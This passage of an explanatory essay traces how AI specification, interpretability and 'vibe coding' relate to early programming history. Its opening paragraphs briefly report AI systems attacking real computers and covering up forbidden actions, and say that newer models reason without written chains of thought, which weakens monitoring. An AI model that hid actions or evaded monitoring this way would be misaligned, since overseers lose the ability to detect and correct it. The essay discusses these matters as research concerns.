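One reason was that developers already need to explain incidents in which AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, and they cannot wait for a theory of the whole network.

Another was that an easier method is becoming less effective. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or programs can check it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because monitoring is one of the ordinary methods they rely on.

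Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult. Methods that translate a network's internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and others, describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular safety problems. The fact that two leading teams made the same decision is good evidence that full explanation is far off. It does not show that it is impossible, and neither team relies on a theorem like Turing's.

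The decision does not contradict Amodei's goal for 2027 either, because people can detect a problem without explaining the whole network. A mechanic can hear that a bearing has worn out without knowing the state of every other part. But people with only this kind of knowledge can promise less, because it helps them find the dangers they have thought to look for, while a complete explanation might also reveal dangers they had not thought of.

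### Programs from plain-language requests

Many people now specify programs every day without calling it that, by describing what they want in ordinary language and letting an AI system write the code. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy named the most relaxed form of this "vibe coding". The start-up investor Y Combinator reported that AI had generated 95% of the code at a quarter of the companies in its winter 2025 group.

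*Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (Meske, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025) describes the shift to requesting software in ordinary language as a move "from deterministic instruction to probabilistic inference". Programmers had already left details to the machine in SQL, a database language from the 1970s, in which they describe the result and the system works out how to get it. But a request in English may have several meanings, unlike an SQL query, whose meaning is defined.

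Someone who asks for the summing program in plain English may not say whether to include n itself, what to do with negative numbers or how large n can be. The AI system then has to decide, and may decide sensibly. If the person tries n = 3 and sees 6, they learn that the sum includes n, but not what the system decided about negative numbers or the size of n.

People who work this way still specify the purpose, try out examples and report what they dislike, but they no longer see the decisions in between unless they read the code or ask about them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that stating what one wants will become a larger part of many jobs, and point out that anyone who has hired an outside company to write software knows how much work it takes.

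When a learned system writes a program, the result is still ordinary code. The computer follows it exactly, and people can test it, trace it or prove things about it. The people who use it may not read it, but a bank that bought a payroll program in 1965 probably didn't read the code either. The bank could, however, ask the programmer what the instructions were meant to do. Meske and colleagues list code that nobody understands and gaps in responsibility among the main risks.

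People have wanted to hand over this work for almost as long as they have been programming. In the 1950s they called compiling "automatic programming". Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026), in *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*, got two early examples running again, with Claude doing much of the detailed work. Herbert Simon's Heuristic Compiler of 1961 could start from a description of part of the computer's memory before and after a task. It found the largest difference, chose an operation to reduce it, and then dealt with the remaining differences. KBEmacs, a 1984 system from MIT, assembled programs from standard patterns that a programmer named in simplified English. Five commands were enough to produce a report-printing program, but the system had only a few dozen patterns.

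When Shrager and colleagues ran one of Simon's published examples, it failed at first. The surviving listing contained two descriptions of the same routine, and the program always tried one kind of description first and gave up when that failed. After they removed the unhelpful description, the program produced exactly the code that Simon had printed. They could explain a fault in a 65-year-old program because its rules were written down. They observe that today's far more capable coding assistants largely lack such explicit theories of programming.

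### Inheritance and resemblance

Some present-day views can be traced to early computing. The proposal for guaranteed safe AI takes its specifications and checkable proofs from research on program correctness, a field in which two of its co-authors, Jeannette Wing and Sanjit Seshia, spent much of their careers. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, another co-author, quoted Wiener's 1960 warning about badly chosen goals. Samuel's influence on training methods is also documented. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto discuss his checkers program in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning as a forerunner of later methods.

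Other similarities may be coincidences. Højmark and colleagues take the term "reward-seeker" from writings from 2023 and 2025, and their account of the idea shows no link to Samuel's checkers program. KBEmacs and today's coding assistants both accept requests in English, but they work so differently that one can infer at most a shared ambition. OpenAI uses the vocabulary of software engineering when it calls its document a "spec" and describes it as "an interface, not an implementation", but the company explains the document's role by comparing it with constitutions and case law.

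When Amodei contrasts learned systems with ordinary software, he expects his readers to assume that a program does something because a person programmed it to, and he thinks he has to correct them. The assumption is clearly still common, but his essay does not show whether people got it from the reassurances of the 1950s, from learning to program, or from using software that mostly worked.

Historians could look for evidence in drafts of the first Model Spec and of Claude's constitution, in the writers' messages, and in interviews about what the writers had read. If an early draft tried to list every wanted behaviour and its writers cited software requirements as their model, that would be strong evidence that they inherited the idea from programming. If they started from employee handbooks or legal codes, the likeness to a program specification would be much weaker evidence.

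Experiments could test whether written guidance can determine a model's behaviour. Researchers could train two copies of a model with the same data and effort, one on detailed rules and the other on a few principles with reasons. They could ask people who had read only the guidance to predict what each copy would do in unfamiliar situations, and then test the copies. They would then need to repeat the tests after changing what each copy had learned about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. If the predictions still held, people could rely on the guidance well beyond the cases its authors had considered.
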